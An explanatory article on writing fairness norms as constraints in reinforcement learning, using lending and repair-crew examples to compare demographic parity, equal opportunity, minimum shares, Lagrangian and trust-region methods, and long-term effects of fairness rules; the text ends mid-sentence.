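# Fairness and other norms as constraints in reinforcement learning

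## What it means to write a norm as a constraint

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, observes the results, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much numerical reward as it can over time. Researchers have applied it to games, robots, hiring and the fine-tuning of language models. The people who use such a program usually want more from it than a high reward. A bank wants profit, for example, but the law and the public also expect it to treat different groups of applicants alike. The bank could reduce the reward whenever the program fails to do so. Or it could treat the norm as a constraint, which means leaving the reward unchanged and searching only among behaviours that satisfy the norm.

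### A lending problem

Suppose a bank lets a program decide on loan applications, one at a time. At each step the program observes a state, which is everything the decision may depend on: the applicant's credit score and group (A or B), and the bank's remaining funds. It then takes an action, approve or reject. It receives a reward, say 10 if the borrower repays with interest and −50 if the borrower defaults, and observes a new state, with another applicant and different remaining funds. A policy is the rule, possibly random, that the program uses to choose an action in each state. A trajectory is one complete run of states and actions, such as a year of applications. The same policy can produce many trajectories because applicants arrive by chance.

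Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, a reward ten steps away counts for about 60% as much as an immediate one. The ordinary goal is to find the policy with the largest expected discounted total reward, which is the average over all the trajectories the policy could produce, weighted by their probability. This set-up is called a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

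Decisions made in sequence affect one another, which matters for norms as well as for profit. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it, so today's approvals affect the scores of future applicants. *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Gajane, Saxena and colleagues, 2022) cites several studies in which a fairness rule designed for a single round of decisions harmed some groups through these later effects.

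### Two measures of equal treatment

A program cannot check a norm like "treat the groups alike" until it is made precise. Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups, while equal opportunity requires equal rates only among the qualified members of each group. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for a loan, and 60 of those in A and 40 of those in B would repay.

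| Rule | Approved in A | Approved in B | Qualified approved in A | Qualified approved in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve 50 per group, qualified applicants first | 50% | 50% | 50 of 60 (83%) | 40 of 40 (100%) |
| Approve three quarters of the qualified, nobody else | 45% | 30% | 45 of 60 (75%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |

The 50-per-group rule satisfies demographic parity but misses equal opportunity by 17 percentage points, while the three-quarters rule satisfies equal opportunity but misses demographic parity by 15 points. The bank could satisfy both norms by following the three-quarters rule and also lending to 15 unqualified applicants from B, but those 15 will not repay.

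*Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) defines both measures using counts from a single run: approvals divided by applicants, or qualified approvals divided by qualified applicants. If nobody from one group applies, the paper sets the gap to zero, so a run without any B applicants counts as perfectly fair. Equal opportunity also depends on knowing who was qualified, which comes out only after the decision, and a bank usually never finds out whether someone it turned down was qualified.

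### The constrained problem

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is an MDP with one or more costs added, each with its own budget. The standard treatment is that of Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, a book about engineering problems in which a single controller has several aims, such as short delays and high throughput, and optimises one of them while keeping the others within fixed limits. With reward $r$, cost $c$, discount factor $\gamma$ and budget $d$, the problem is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

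$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d .$$

The bank might set the cost at 1 each time the program rejects an applicant with a score above 700, and at 0 otherwise. With no discounting and a budget of 5, the program may average at most five such rejections a year.

Demographic parity can be written as a constraint by assigning a cost to each approval. If half of all applicants come from each group, let the cost be +2 for each approval in group A and −2 for each approval in group B. The average cost per decision then equals A's approval rate minus B's. Limiting both this average and its negative to, say, 0.05 keeps the gap within five percentage points in either direction.

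An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a CMDP may not. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a two-state example that can be adapted to lending. A quarter of applicants are sound, and the bank approves them all; each brings 1 unit of profit and lowers the bank's risk by 1. The other three quarters are marginal, and approving one of them brings 1 unit of profit but raises risk by 1. The constraint is that risk must not rise on average. Approving every marginal applicant violates it. Approving none satisfies it and earns 0.25 per applicant. Approving each marginal applicant with probability one third just meets the constraint and earns 0.5. The best permitted policy is therefore a lottery among people who look identical on paper, and the post acknowledges that such lotteries are hard to account for and explain.

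### Every state, every run, or the average

The limit in a CMDP applies to an average over runs. Many norms are stricter, so it helps to have separate names for the kinds of limit.

A state constraint is a condition that every visited state must satisfy. For example, the bank's reserves must never fall below 8% of its loans. A trajectory constraint is a condition on a whole run, and may depend on the order or number of past events. For example, each year the bank may reject at most five applicants who score above 700. An expectation constraint is a condition on the average over all runs, which single runs may violate. If the bank may make an average of five such rejections a year, a year with ten is acceptable as long as a year with none is equally likely.

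*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sorts seven common formulations into those that limit an expected value and those that must hold with probability one. The survey's "state constraint" limits the expected number of visits to forbidden states, which is an average unless the limit is zero. The probability-one formulations are usually safer but earn less reward. The survey also shows how to turn a budget for a whole run into a condition on each step by tracking how much of the budget remains. A bank that has used three of its five allowed rejections has two left, and the program only needs to check that the next decision stays within that limit. This works because the costs are never negative. An approval gap can shrink as well as grow, so tracking it takes more care.

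A limit on probability falls between "on average" and "always". It might require, for instance, that reserves stay above the floor for the entire year in at least 95% of runs. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a limit on expected cost can imply a limit on probability if the cost is chosen suitably, but that the two are not equivalent. Suppose reserves fall below the floor in one run out of a hundred, and stay there for 50 days when they do. The probability of a breach is 0.01, while the expected number of days in breach is 0.5. This policy meets a 5% limit on the probability but exceeds a limit of 0.05 on the expected number of days by a factor of ten.

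A policy can satisfy a fairness constraint on average and still violate it as badly as possible in every run. Suppose 100 people from each group apply for loans, and the program tosses a fair coin before it reads any applications. On heads it accepts all of group A and rejects all of group B, and on tails it does the reverse. Every applicant has a 50% chance of a loan, and the parity cost defined above averages +1 on heads and −1 on tails, so its expectation is zero. The policy therefore satisfies demographic parity as an expectation constraint, even with a tolerance of zero, although in every run one group gets 100 loans and the other gets none.

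If the bank had limited the expected absolute gap, the coin-flip policy would have failed as badly as any policy can, because the absolute gap is 1 whichever way the coin lands. But the final absolute gap is not a sum of per-decision costs, so it does not fit the CMDP formula unless the state includes a running count of who has applied and who has been successful.

The literature on dividing goods has examples similar to the coin. In *Best of Both Worlds*, Freeman, Shah and Vaish (2020) consider giving an entire set of goods to one person chosen at random. Nobody has reason to envy anybody before the draw (ex ante), but everybody else envies the winner after it (ex post). *Fair Prophets* (2026), which studies how to divide a budget when people's values are revealed one at a time, says that the order of averaging and judging is "not a cosmetic distinction", because a policy judged on averages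 can let luck even out across runs, while one judged on each run must balance the allocation as it goes, without knowing what comes next. Cano and colleagues object that existing methods for sequential decisions secure fairness only on average, which leaves individual runs open to bias.

Lotteries are not unfair in general. If two people want one indivisible thing, one of them will lose, and a coin toss may be the best option available. According to *What is the general Welfare?* (2025), democratic societies usually hold to equal treatment ex post but accept exceptions, notably randomised experiments, which are informative because similar people receive different treatments. The coin-tossing bank is objectionable because it had 100 loans to give and could easily have split them. A lottery can sometimes be fair both ex ante and ex post. Freeman and colleagues construct one that is exactly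 envy-free ex ante, and in every possible outcome, removing a single good from the envied person's bundle would eliminate any remaining envy.

Requiring parity on every run also has a drawback. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a case that can be illustrated with ten applicants and a permitted gap in approval rates of less than 0.1. Suppose the first nine applicants all come from group A. If the tenth comes from group B, B's approval rate will be either 0 or 1 because it depends on one person. The gap stays within the limit only if all nine A applicants received the same decision. A program that must guarantee parity on every run therefore has to treat those nine identically, whatever their merits, in case the last applicant comes from B.

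Expectation constraints can also conflict with Bellman's principle of optimality, on which much of the theory of MDPs rests. The principle holds that the remainder of an optimal plan is itself optimal from whatever state the plan has reached. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) reports that under limits on expected frequencies, the only optimal policy can violate this principle, and that limits on each run avoid this problem. Intuitively, when the limit applies to an average, what the bank may do in this run depends on what it would have done in runs that never happened.

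### Why not simply use a penalty?

The familiar alternative is to fold the norm into the reward and maximise profit minus $w$ times the approval gap. The weight $w$ sets how much profit to give up for each point by which the gap shrinks, and somebody has to pick it before training without knowing what gap it will produce. With a constraint, they set the largest acceptable gap directly, such as five points. In *Position*, a paper on deep learning generally, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue that a coefficient has no meaning on its own, while a limit is in the same units as the quantity it limits.

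Worse, there may be no weight that works. In the example of the marginal applicants, subtracting $w$ times risk from profit makes approving one of them worth $1-w$. If the weight is below 1, the best policy approves them all and breaks the limit; if it is above 1, the best policy approves none and forgoes half the attainable profit. At exactly 1, every policy scores the same, so the reward gives no reason to choose the one-in-three lottery. The "scalarization fallacy" is the blog post's name for the belief that the right weight will solve the problem. Ramirez and colleagues prove a similar failure for a problem without lotteries, minimising $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ below a limit. Every fixed weight pushes the answer to one end of the range, but the correct answer lies in between.

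Ramirez and colleagues also ran a small classification test, without reinforcement learning, in which the average predicted probability of one class had to reach 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and all missed the target. Fourteen left the average at 54% or lower, and six pushed it to 75% or higher. A method that adjusts the weight during training until the constraint holds (the next section explains how) hit the target in 15 of 20 settings, with 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the penalty weight that came closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search would probably have found a usable weight, but their concern is how much searching that takes when each attempt is a full training run.

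For norms in particular, the argument about accountability seems stronger than the one about tuning. An engineer who raises the limit on the fairness gap from five points to eight has visibly relaxed the requirement, while lowering a fairness weight looks like routine adjustment and can widen the gap without anybody reporting it. An outsider can also check whether a lender's gap is under five points, but a weight of 3 gives them nothing comparable to check.

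Ramirez and colleagues still recommend penalties for soft preferences and for quantities with no clear threshold, where a hard limit would be more precise than the problem warrants. They also acknowledge that constrained training can oscillate, and that a model may satisfy a constraint on its training data but violate it on new cases, though penalties do not prevent the second problem either. A constraint also still implies an exchange rate. For a limit of five points, the rate is roughly the extra profit the bank would make if the limit were six, but the bank does not have to guess it in advance.

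### What remains to be chosen

The bank still has to choose the measure, the threshold and the scope, and the CMDP formula does not determine any of them.

Fairness can be measured in many ways. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Reuel and Ma, 2024) lists definitions based on social welfare, proportional shares, the spread of outcomes and the long-run value of each action, among others. *SCALES* (Balakrishnan, Bi and Soh, 2022) expresses a range of fairness principles as parts of a CMDP and illustrates the choice between them with a government that hands out health subsidies. The government might require that no decision would change if the applicant's gender were different, require that men and women benefit equally overall, or let gender influence decisions only through a person's health. All three are reasonable but can lead to different policies, and Balakrishnan and colleagues say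 that the choice reflects the social values of whoever makes it. A measure can also allow solutions that nobody wanted. For example, a program that rejects every applicant from both groups has an approval gap of zero. A later section discusses the harder question of whether every norm has a workable measure.

The decision maker sets the threshold, and its meaning depends on the measure. If the bank approves 10% of group A and 5% of group B, it meets a five-point limit on the difference, although applicants from A are twice as likely to get a loan. A limit below two on the ratio of the two rates would rule this out.

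Scope includes the period over which the bank measures parity, as well as the choice between states, runs and averages. Suppose the bank checks parity every month. In January, 90 people from group A and 10 from group B apply, and it approves everyone. In February, 10 from A and 90 from B apply, and it rejects everyone. The two groups' approval rates are equal in each month, but over both months together the bank has approved 90% of group A and 10% of group B.

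## Guaranteeing each group a minimum share of a resource

The fairness norm that fits a CMDP most easily is a minimum share, which requires each district, client or group to receive at least a fixed share of what the program distributes. Refusing everyone would satisfy a rule that approval rates must be equal, but it would not satisfy a minimum share.

In *Long-Term Resource Allocation Fairness in Average Markov Decision Process (AMDP) Environment*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2022) study how to guarantee that a policy visits each state at least a minimum fraction of the time. One of their examples is a server that runs computing jobs for several paying clients. If it maximises revenue, it always serves the highest-paying client first. The operator can protect the others by requiring each client's queue to be short on, say, at least a fifth of all time steps. The same definition covers hiring.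 A company cannot keep its workforce diverse every day, because people resign at random, but it can require the workforce to meet a diversity target on 90% of days.

### The floor as a linear inequality

An occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. For a policy that runs indefinitely, $x(s,a)$ is the long-run fraction of steps on which it is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. In a discounted problem, $x(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t=s, a_t=a)$.

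The average reward is a complicated function of the policy, but it is a simple weighted sum of the occupancies. If the transition probabilities $P$ are known, the best policy therefore comes from a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly:

$$\max_{x \ge 0} \; \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \sum_a x(s',a) = \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x(s,a) \;\text{ for every state } s', \qquad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a) = 1,$$

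$$\sum_{s \in g} \sum_a x(s,a) \ge \rho_g \;\text{ for every group } g.$$

The first condition requires the program to enter each state as often as it leaves it. Without this condition, the solution could spend all its time in the highest-reward state without ever having to get there. The last line expresses the norm as one linear inequality per group, where $\rho_g$ is the group's guaranteed share and the sum runs over the states in the group. (Ghalme and colleagues treat each state as its own group.) In the terms of the previous section, each visit to the group has a cost of −1 and the budget is $-\rho_g$. The policy recovered from the solution takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x(s,a)/\sum_{a'} x(s,a')$.

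Equal approval rates are harder to write this way because each rate is a ratio of two occupancies. Using the same kind of occupancy for the reward and the floor also matters. Ghalme and colleagues say they know of no immediate convex formulation for a discounted reward combined with a floor on long-run visits.

They assume that every policy keeps returning to every state. Then, in almost any single long run, the share of visits approaches the expected share, so the floor holds on each run and not only on average. The coin-tossing bank could not exploit this floor. But the floor applies only in the long run and does not limit how long a district may wait between visits.

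### What a larger share costs

Ghalme and colleagues test their method on a problem with three states, which can be pictured as three districts served by one repair crew. The crew moves at every step. If it heads clockwise (from district 1 to 2, 2 to 3, or 3 to 1), it reaches the intended district with probability 0.9 and ends up in the other one with probability 0.1. The same probabilities apply if it heads anticlockwise. Heading clockwise from district 1 earns a reward of 1, and every other choice earns 0.1.

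Without a floor, the best policy returns to district 1 as fast as it can by moving clockwise from districts 1 and 3 and anticlockwise from district 2. It earns 0.526 per step on average and spends 47.4% of its time in district 1, 43.5% in district 2 and 9.1% in district 3, which it reaches only when a move goes wrong.

Now suppose the three districts must get at least 10%, 10% and 25% of visits. Only the third floor binds, since the other two districts already get far more than they need. Ghalme and colleagues plot how reward falls as the third floor rises from 10% to 30%. The example is small enough to solve exactly, which gives these values:

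| Floor for district 3 | Average reward | Chance of heading on to district 3 from district 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (it gets 9.1%) | 0.526 | 0% |
| 10% | 0.522 | 3% |
| 15% | 0.496 | 20% |
| 20% | 0.469 | 39% |
| 25% | 0.443 | 59% |
| 30% | 0.417 | 83% |

Guaranteeing each group at least 25% of the resource reduces the reward by 16%. Each further percentage point lowers the reward by about 0.0052, or 0.521 per unit of share.

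As with the marginal applicants in the previous section, the best permitted policy has to randomise, here between turning back from district 2 and going on to district 3. Always going on would give district 3 a third of all visits, which is more than any of these floors requires. In general, each binding floor can add one action to the linear program's solution, so with a single binding floor the policy needs to randomise in at most one state.

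Some floors are impossible to meet. If district 3 receives 5% of visits whatever the crew does, no policy can guarantee it 10%. Ghalme and colleagues add a "fair action" that moves the program to a state chosen uniformly at random. With $n$ states, this makes any set of floors below $1/n$ achievable. A server might have a similar action, but a repair crew does not.

Their own algorithm needs only a simulator that can sample the next state from any state and action, not the transition probabilities. In the three-state test, averaged over 100 runs of up to 20,000 steps, visits to the third state approached 25% and reward approached its optimum. All of the evidence comes from this one simulated problem. The number of samples their theorem requires grows steeply as the floors approach $1/n$. With three states, raising the highest floor from 10% to 30% multiplies this worst-case bound by about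 34.

### Adjusting the price of a violation

A program that learns by trial and error often has no such simulator. The usual method is then Lagrangian relaxation, which pays the program a bonus $\lambda$ for each visit to the protected district and adjusts the bonus during training. The bonus is the Lagrange multiplier. After each round,

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\rho - \text{observed share})\big),$$

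where $\eta$ is a step size. If the district got less than its floor, the bonus rises; if it got more, the bonus falls. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, use the same rule for costs, raising the multiplier when an episode's cost exceeds the budget. Methods that alternate between improving the policy and updating the multiplier are called primal-dual. Their appeal is that, for any given $\lambda$, the program faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

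Suppose the repair crew problem has a 25% floor and $\eta = 1$, and the program finds the best policy for each bonus. With no bonus, district 3 gets 9.1% of visits, 15.9 points below the floor, so $\lambda$ rises to 0.159. It rises by the same amount in each of the next three rounds and reaches 0.636. This is above 0.521, the rate at which extra visits reduce reward, so the best policy is now to go on to district 3 every time. The district then gets a third of all visits, and $\lambda$ falls by 0.083 per round. After two rounds it is back below 0.521, and the crew neglects the district again. From then on, the crew overserves district 3 in roughly two of every three rounds and neglects it in the other.

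Averaged over many rounds, district 3 gets its 25% and the reward is 0.443, exactly the optimum. But each round's policy gives the district either 9.1% or 33.3% of the crew's visits, so the city is left with one of these if training stops at an arbitrary round. Like the fixed penalty weights in the previous section, a fixed bonus does not solve this problem. At a bonus of exactly 0.521, the two policies and every mixture of them score the same, so the bonus does not favor the one that gives 25%.

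*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a starker example. A robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much as possible in a third place between them. Tossing a fair coin at every step solves the problem. But if both multipliers are below 1, the best policy returns to the middle whenever it can, and if either is above 1, the best policy goes to one region and stays there. If both equal 1, every policy is optimal.

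Some researchers disagree about how much this matters. Girstl and colleagues write that Lagrangian training is guaranteed to converge to the optimal policy, given unlimited data, because CMDPs have no duality gap. With no gap, the right multiplier gives the best achievable reward, but Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that it may not yield a policy that achieves that reward. The repair crew is an example where it does not. The guarantee holds when only one policy is optimal at the final multiplier, which is impossible if the best permitted policy has to randomise.

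Their solution is to keep updating the multiplier after training. The program learns a policy that takes the current $\lambda$ as part of its state, so it can act at any bonus, and in use the bonus keeps rising and falling in response to the district's actual share. The multiplier therefore records how far the district has fallen behind. They prove that if some policy can exceed every floor, then every floor holds in the long run with probability one, and the reward falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to $\eta$. In a simulation with four regions and floors of 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, all 100 runs met every floor.

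One could also use the policy from a randomly chosen training round, or average the policies into one. This is easy for the crew, but with neural networks it means storing a great many of them, since averaging their parameters does not average their behaviour.

### Limiting each update

In real training, unlike in the crew example, the policy takes time to respond to a new multiplier. In one of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' primal-dual runs, the multiplier crossed the critical value about 8,000 training episodes before the policy changed, and kept growing in the meantime. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) describes a general pattern in which violations persist for too long while the multiplier is small, the policy becomes overcautious once it is large, and training swings between the two.

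Constrained Policy Optimization, or CPO, handles the constraint inside each update instead. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, designed it for neural networks that control simulated robots. Each update has three steps:

1. Run the current policy $\pi_k$ and record states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. Estimate each action's advantage, meaning how much more reward it brings than the policy's usual behaviour in that state, and do the same for cost.
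3. Choose the new policy with the largest predicted gain in reward among those that are predicted to stay within the budget and that differ little from $\pi_k$.

In symbols, with reward advantage $A$, cost advantage $A_C$ and expected total cost $J_C$, the third step is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C(s,a)\big] \le d, \qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta .$$

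The expectations use the states that the old policy visited and the actions that the new one would take there. The last condition keeps this substitution reasonable by limiting the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. The policies within this limit form the "trust region".

Because the predictions are approximate, the new policy can still overspend. Achiam and colleagues prove that its cost is at most

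$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the second term is about 1,400 times $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is as small as 0.01, the guarantee still permits an overspend of 14. A stricter version of the update would never overspend at all, but they judged its steps too small to be practical.

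Belouadah and colleagues compared twelve methods on nine simulated robot tasks, each with a cost limit of 25. CPO finished above the limit on at least four tasks, with a cost of 33.3 on the worst. A standard Lagrangian method also finished above the limit on four, in two cases by less than one unit. Their own method adds a correction that applies only when the cost exceeds the limit and is gentler where small changes in the policy have a large effect on cost. It finished below the limit on all nine tasks. None of the tasks involves fairness, but the results give an idea of how well such methods keep costs within a limit in practice.

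When the guarantee is a minimum share of public services, where training takes place matters a good deal. Neglecting district 3 for a thousand rounds in a simulator harms nobody. If the crew learns on the job, residents who need repairs during those rounds go without them, and meeting the minimum on average over the long run does not make up for that.

### Very many overlapping groups

Guaranteeing a minimum share to a broad group does not protect the smaller groups inside it. If a city gives half of its services to rich women and half to poor men, women and poor residents each receive half, but poor women receive nothing. Protecting every combination of 20 yes-or-no attributes would take over a million constraints, and ordinary Lagrangian training would need a multiplier for each.

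In *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025) put the floor on the reward that each group receives, not on visits. They set up a repeated game between a learner and a regulator. In each round, the regulator finds a group that is doing badly and puts a large weight on its reward. It does this with an optimisation routine that searches over group definitions, such as "poor and female and over 60", without listing or evaluating them one by one. The learner then solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the weighted reward.

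When there are few enough states to tabulate, the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy is at most polynomial in the number of states and the logarithm of the number of groups (the natural logarithm of a million is about 14). A similar result holds for large state spaces, but it depends on the number of attributes instead of the number of states, and it requires that a small set of test cases can tell any two groups apart. Groups defined by combinations of attributes meet this condition. Both results assume that the search routine and the learner work well, which can be hard to achieve.

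In the experiment by Eaton and colleagues, the program moves around a small network whose nodes fall into three groups, worth 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 per step. Without a required minimum for each group, it goes to a node in the richest group and stays there. When each group had to receive an average reward of at least 0.04, all three reached it within a few rounds. This requirement lowers the highest possible total from 0.30 to 0.20 per step, because the program must spend at least 40% of its time in the poorest group and 20% in the middle one. But the three groups do not overlap, and the algorithm is a simpler variant that is only known to converge eventually. The experiment therefore shows that the game can work, but it does not test the claim about vast numbers of intersecting groups, which rests on the proofs.

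The solution is also a lottery over policies, so it has the same problem as the coin-tossing bank. Eaton and colleagues acknowledge that any single policy in the lottery might violate the floors badly. They propose counting a group's shortfall $h$ as $\max\{h, 0\}$, so that a surplus under one policy cannot cancel a shortfall under another. In the appendix, however, they apply this to the shortfall averaged over the lottery, which they note does not change which lotteries are permitted. A fifty-fifty draw between a policy that serves only group A and one that serves only group B can therefore still pass. Taking the maximum for each policy before averaging would exclude it.

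A rule that protects most groups instead of all of them is easier to satisfy, but the groups left out may well be the hardest to serve. *Selection of the Best Policy under Fairness Constraints for Subpopulations* (2026) studies how to choose from a finite list of policies when every subpopulation must reach a minimum average performance, and extends this to rules such as "at least p% of subpopulations exceed the threshold".

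### Other fairness principles in the same framework

SCALES, the framework by Balakrishnan and colleagues mentioned in the previous section, expresses other principles in a CMDP by changing the reward, adding constraints, or both. Some of its constraints can be computed directly from trajectories. Others need a causal model to determine how an outcome would change if a person's gender were different.

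| Principle | How SCALES expresses it |
|---|---|
| Maximin: help whoever is worst off | The reward at each step uses the smallest individual payoff instead of the sum |
| Equity theory: reward people in proportion to their contribution | A limit on the gap between any two people's ratios of reward to contribution |
| Group outcome fairness: gender should not affect benefits | A limit on the total causal effect of gender on benefits |
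| Path-specific procedural fairness: gender should not directly affect decisions | A limit on the causal effect of gender on the decision, counting only the direct path |

Maximin is part of the objective here, so it is not strictly a constraint. Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026), in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, also build fairness into the objective, for a platform that divides resources among many participants. They prove that if the participants are all alike, maximising the platform's reward plus the participants' average reward is enough, using a policy that treats them interchangeably. Floors are more useful when people or places differ, as the three districts do.

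Balakrishnan and colleagues solve their problems with CPO. Some of their costs depend on the policy itself, which standard CPO does not allow for. They report that it still performed well enough in their cases. One case uses data from COMPAS, a risk assessment tool for US courts, to decide who should be detained before trial. They compared limiting the total effect of race on the decision, limiting only its direct effect, and hiding race from the program. All three narrowed the gap in detention rates. Hiding race narrowed it most but lost the most reward.

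In their simulation of health subsidies, gender directly affects the cost of a subsidy, and the policy that maximises reward almost always gives the subsidy to men and never to women. Under group outcome fairness, women received subsidies more often than men, the gap in benefits shrank considerably, and total reward fell by about 20%. At least three of the five fairness principles they imposed led to a policy that denied the subsidy to everyone. These policies satisfied their constraints because gender no longer made any difference, but a guaranteed minimum share of subsidies for each gender would have ruled them out.

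## Equal approval rates in repeated lending

A minimum share suits a repair crew better than a bank, because the right number of loans for a group depends on how many of its members apply and how many can repay. Fairness rules for lending usually compare rates instead, such as the percentage of each group's qualified applicants that the bank approves. In repeated lending, today's approvals also affect who qualifies later.

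### The lending simulator

Much of the research on this problem uses a simulator that D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues released in 2020. Srinivasan explains in *ML-fairness-gym* (2020) that the simulated applicants come from two groups, and the bank sees each applicant's group and credit score. The score determines the chance of repayment, and group 2 starts with lower scores on average. A repaid loan raises the bank's cash and the borrower's score, and a default lowers both.

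The simulation compares two banks. One sets the score threshold that earns the most money. The other also tries to earn the most money, but under an equal opportunity constraint: it must approve applicants who would repay at the same rate in both groups. To comply, the second bank sometimes uses a lower threshold for group 2. Group 2 then gets significantly more loans, but its scores fall, and the credit gap between the groups ends up wider than under the first bank. Srinivasan points out that group 2 could be called better or worse off, depending on whether one counts loans or scores.

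Suppose repaying a loan adds 10 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting takes off 50. An applicant with a 90% chance of repaying gains 4 points on average from a loan, but one with a 75% chance loses 5. A fairness rule that makes the bank lend to the second applicant therefore lowers the average score of that applicant's group. If a default took off only 20 points, the second applicant would gain 2.5 points on average, and the same rule would raise the group's average score.

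So the result depends on numbers the simulation's designer picks, and Srinivasan calls the whole problem "highly simplified and stylized". *FairSense* (2025) notes that rejection may also do harm, because people who are turned down may apply elsewhere, and the resulting credit checks can lower their scores further.

Other simulations have also found that one-round rules do not keep groups equal later. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024) tests a method designed to keep approval rates for applicants who would repay close between groups. The method did so, but it left a larger credit gap than the paper's own method and approved fewer of those applicants. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) studies banks that never learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid. It finds the same weakness in one-round rules in a simulation where scores run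 from 1 to 10 and rise by one after repayment.

Hu and Zhang (2022), in *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, simulated five rounds of loans and measured two gaps. The short-term gap is the direct effect of an applicant's group on the current decision. The long-term gap is the effect of group that reaches the decision through the applicant's finances, which earlier decisions partly shaped. With a model trained for equal opportunity, the short-term gap stayed at 1 to 2 percentage points, while the long-term gap grew from 8 points to 35. With no fairness rule, the long-term gap grew from 6 points to 34.

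This is better evidence that the rule failed to help than that it did harm. Hu and Zhang trained the model once, on data pooled from all five rounds, so the training did not enforce equal opportunity separately in each round. Their simulation also improves one group's finances by 1.0 per round and the other's by 0.2, regardless of the bank's decisions, which may explain part of the growing gap.

### How the same rule can have opposite effects

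Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, study where such a process ends up. Let $q_t$ be the share of a group that is qualified in round $t$. Let $g_0$ be the chance that an unqualified member becomes qualified by the next round, and $g_1$ the chance that a qualified member stays qualified. Then

$$q_{t+1} = (1-q_t)\,g_0 + q_t\,g_1,$$

and if $g_0$ and $g_1$ stay fixed, the share settles at $g_0/(1-g_1+g_0)$. Both chances depend on the bank, because approved and rejected people may fare differently afterwards. Approval may give people resources that help them stay qualified, which Zhang and colleagues call the "leg-up" effect. Or approved people may see less reason to make an effort, which they call "lack of motivation".

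Suppose a fairness rule raises a group's approval rate from 40% to 60%. For simplicity, suppose also that the bank cannot tell who is qualified, so it approves the same share of qualified and unqualified applicants. In the leg-up case, an approved person becomes qualified with probability 0.5 if unqualified, and stays qualified with probability 0.9 if already qualified. For a rejected person, these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.6. In the lack-of-motivation case, the probabilities for approved and rejected people are swapped.

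| | Qualified in the long run, 40% approved | Qualified in the long run, 60% approved |
|---|---|---|
| Leg-up | 53% | 63% |
| Lack of motivation | 63% | 53% |

The rule raises the qualified share by ten points in one case and lowers it by ten in the other. Assuming that each process has only one equilibrium, Zhang and colleagues prove more general versions of this result for a bank that maximises each round's profit subject to demographic parity or equal opportunity. Suppose equally qualified people from both groups get similar scores, but the groups respond differently to decisions. Both rules then narrow the long-run gap in qualification when the leg-up effect dominates, and widen it or leave it unchanged when lack of motivation dominates.

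The effect of either rule also depends on how scores are distributed. Suppose the groups respond alike and benefit from a leg-up, but unqualified members of group B tend to score lower than unqualified members of group A. If good loans are profitable enough compared with the cost of bad ones, equal opportunity always narrows the gap in qualification. Demographic parity may also narrow it, or may overshoot and leave group A less qualified than group B. In some cases, the groups would have become equally qualified with no rule, and either rule creates a gap.

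These results help explain why simulations disagree. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) used a dataset of about 300,000 credit scores and a different model of how people respond. In its simulations, equal opportunity harmed one group at first but eventually improved both. Zhang and colleagues' simulations with credit scores assumed a leg-up effect. In these, demographic parity generally produced more equal repayment rates than equal opportunity, which sometimes widened the gap.

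A bank or regulator would therefore need to know how borrowers respond before predicting what a one-round rule will do. Zhang and colleagues show that if the groups respond too differently, no pair of score thresholds will make them equally qualified in the long run. In their model, helping people become or stay qualified, whether the bank approved or rejected them, always raises the long-run qualification rate. They cite research on group lending in which training and leadership improved repayment.

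### Parity at every step or over the whole run

The bank in that analysis looks only one round ahead. Deng, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, let it plan for total reward over several rounds, but require parity in each of them. For demographic parity, the condition at every step $h$ is

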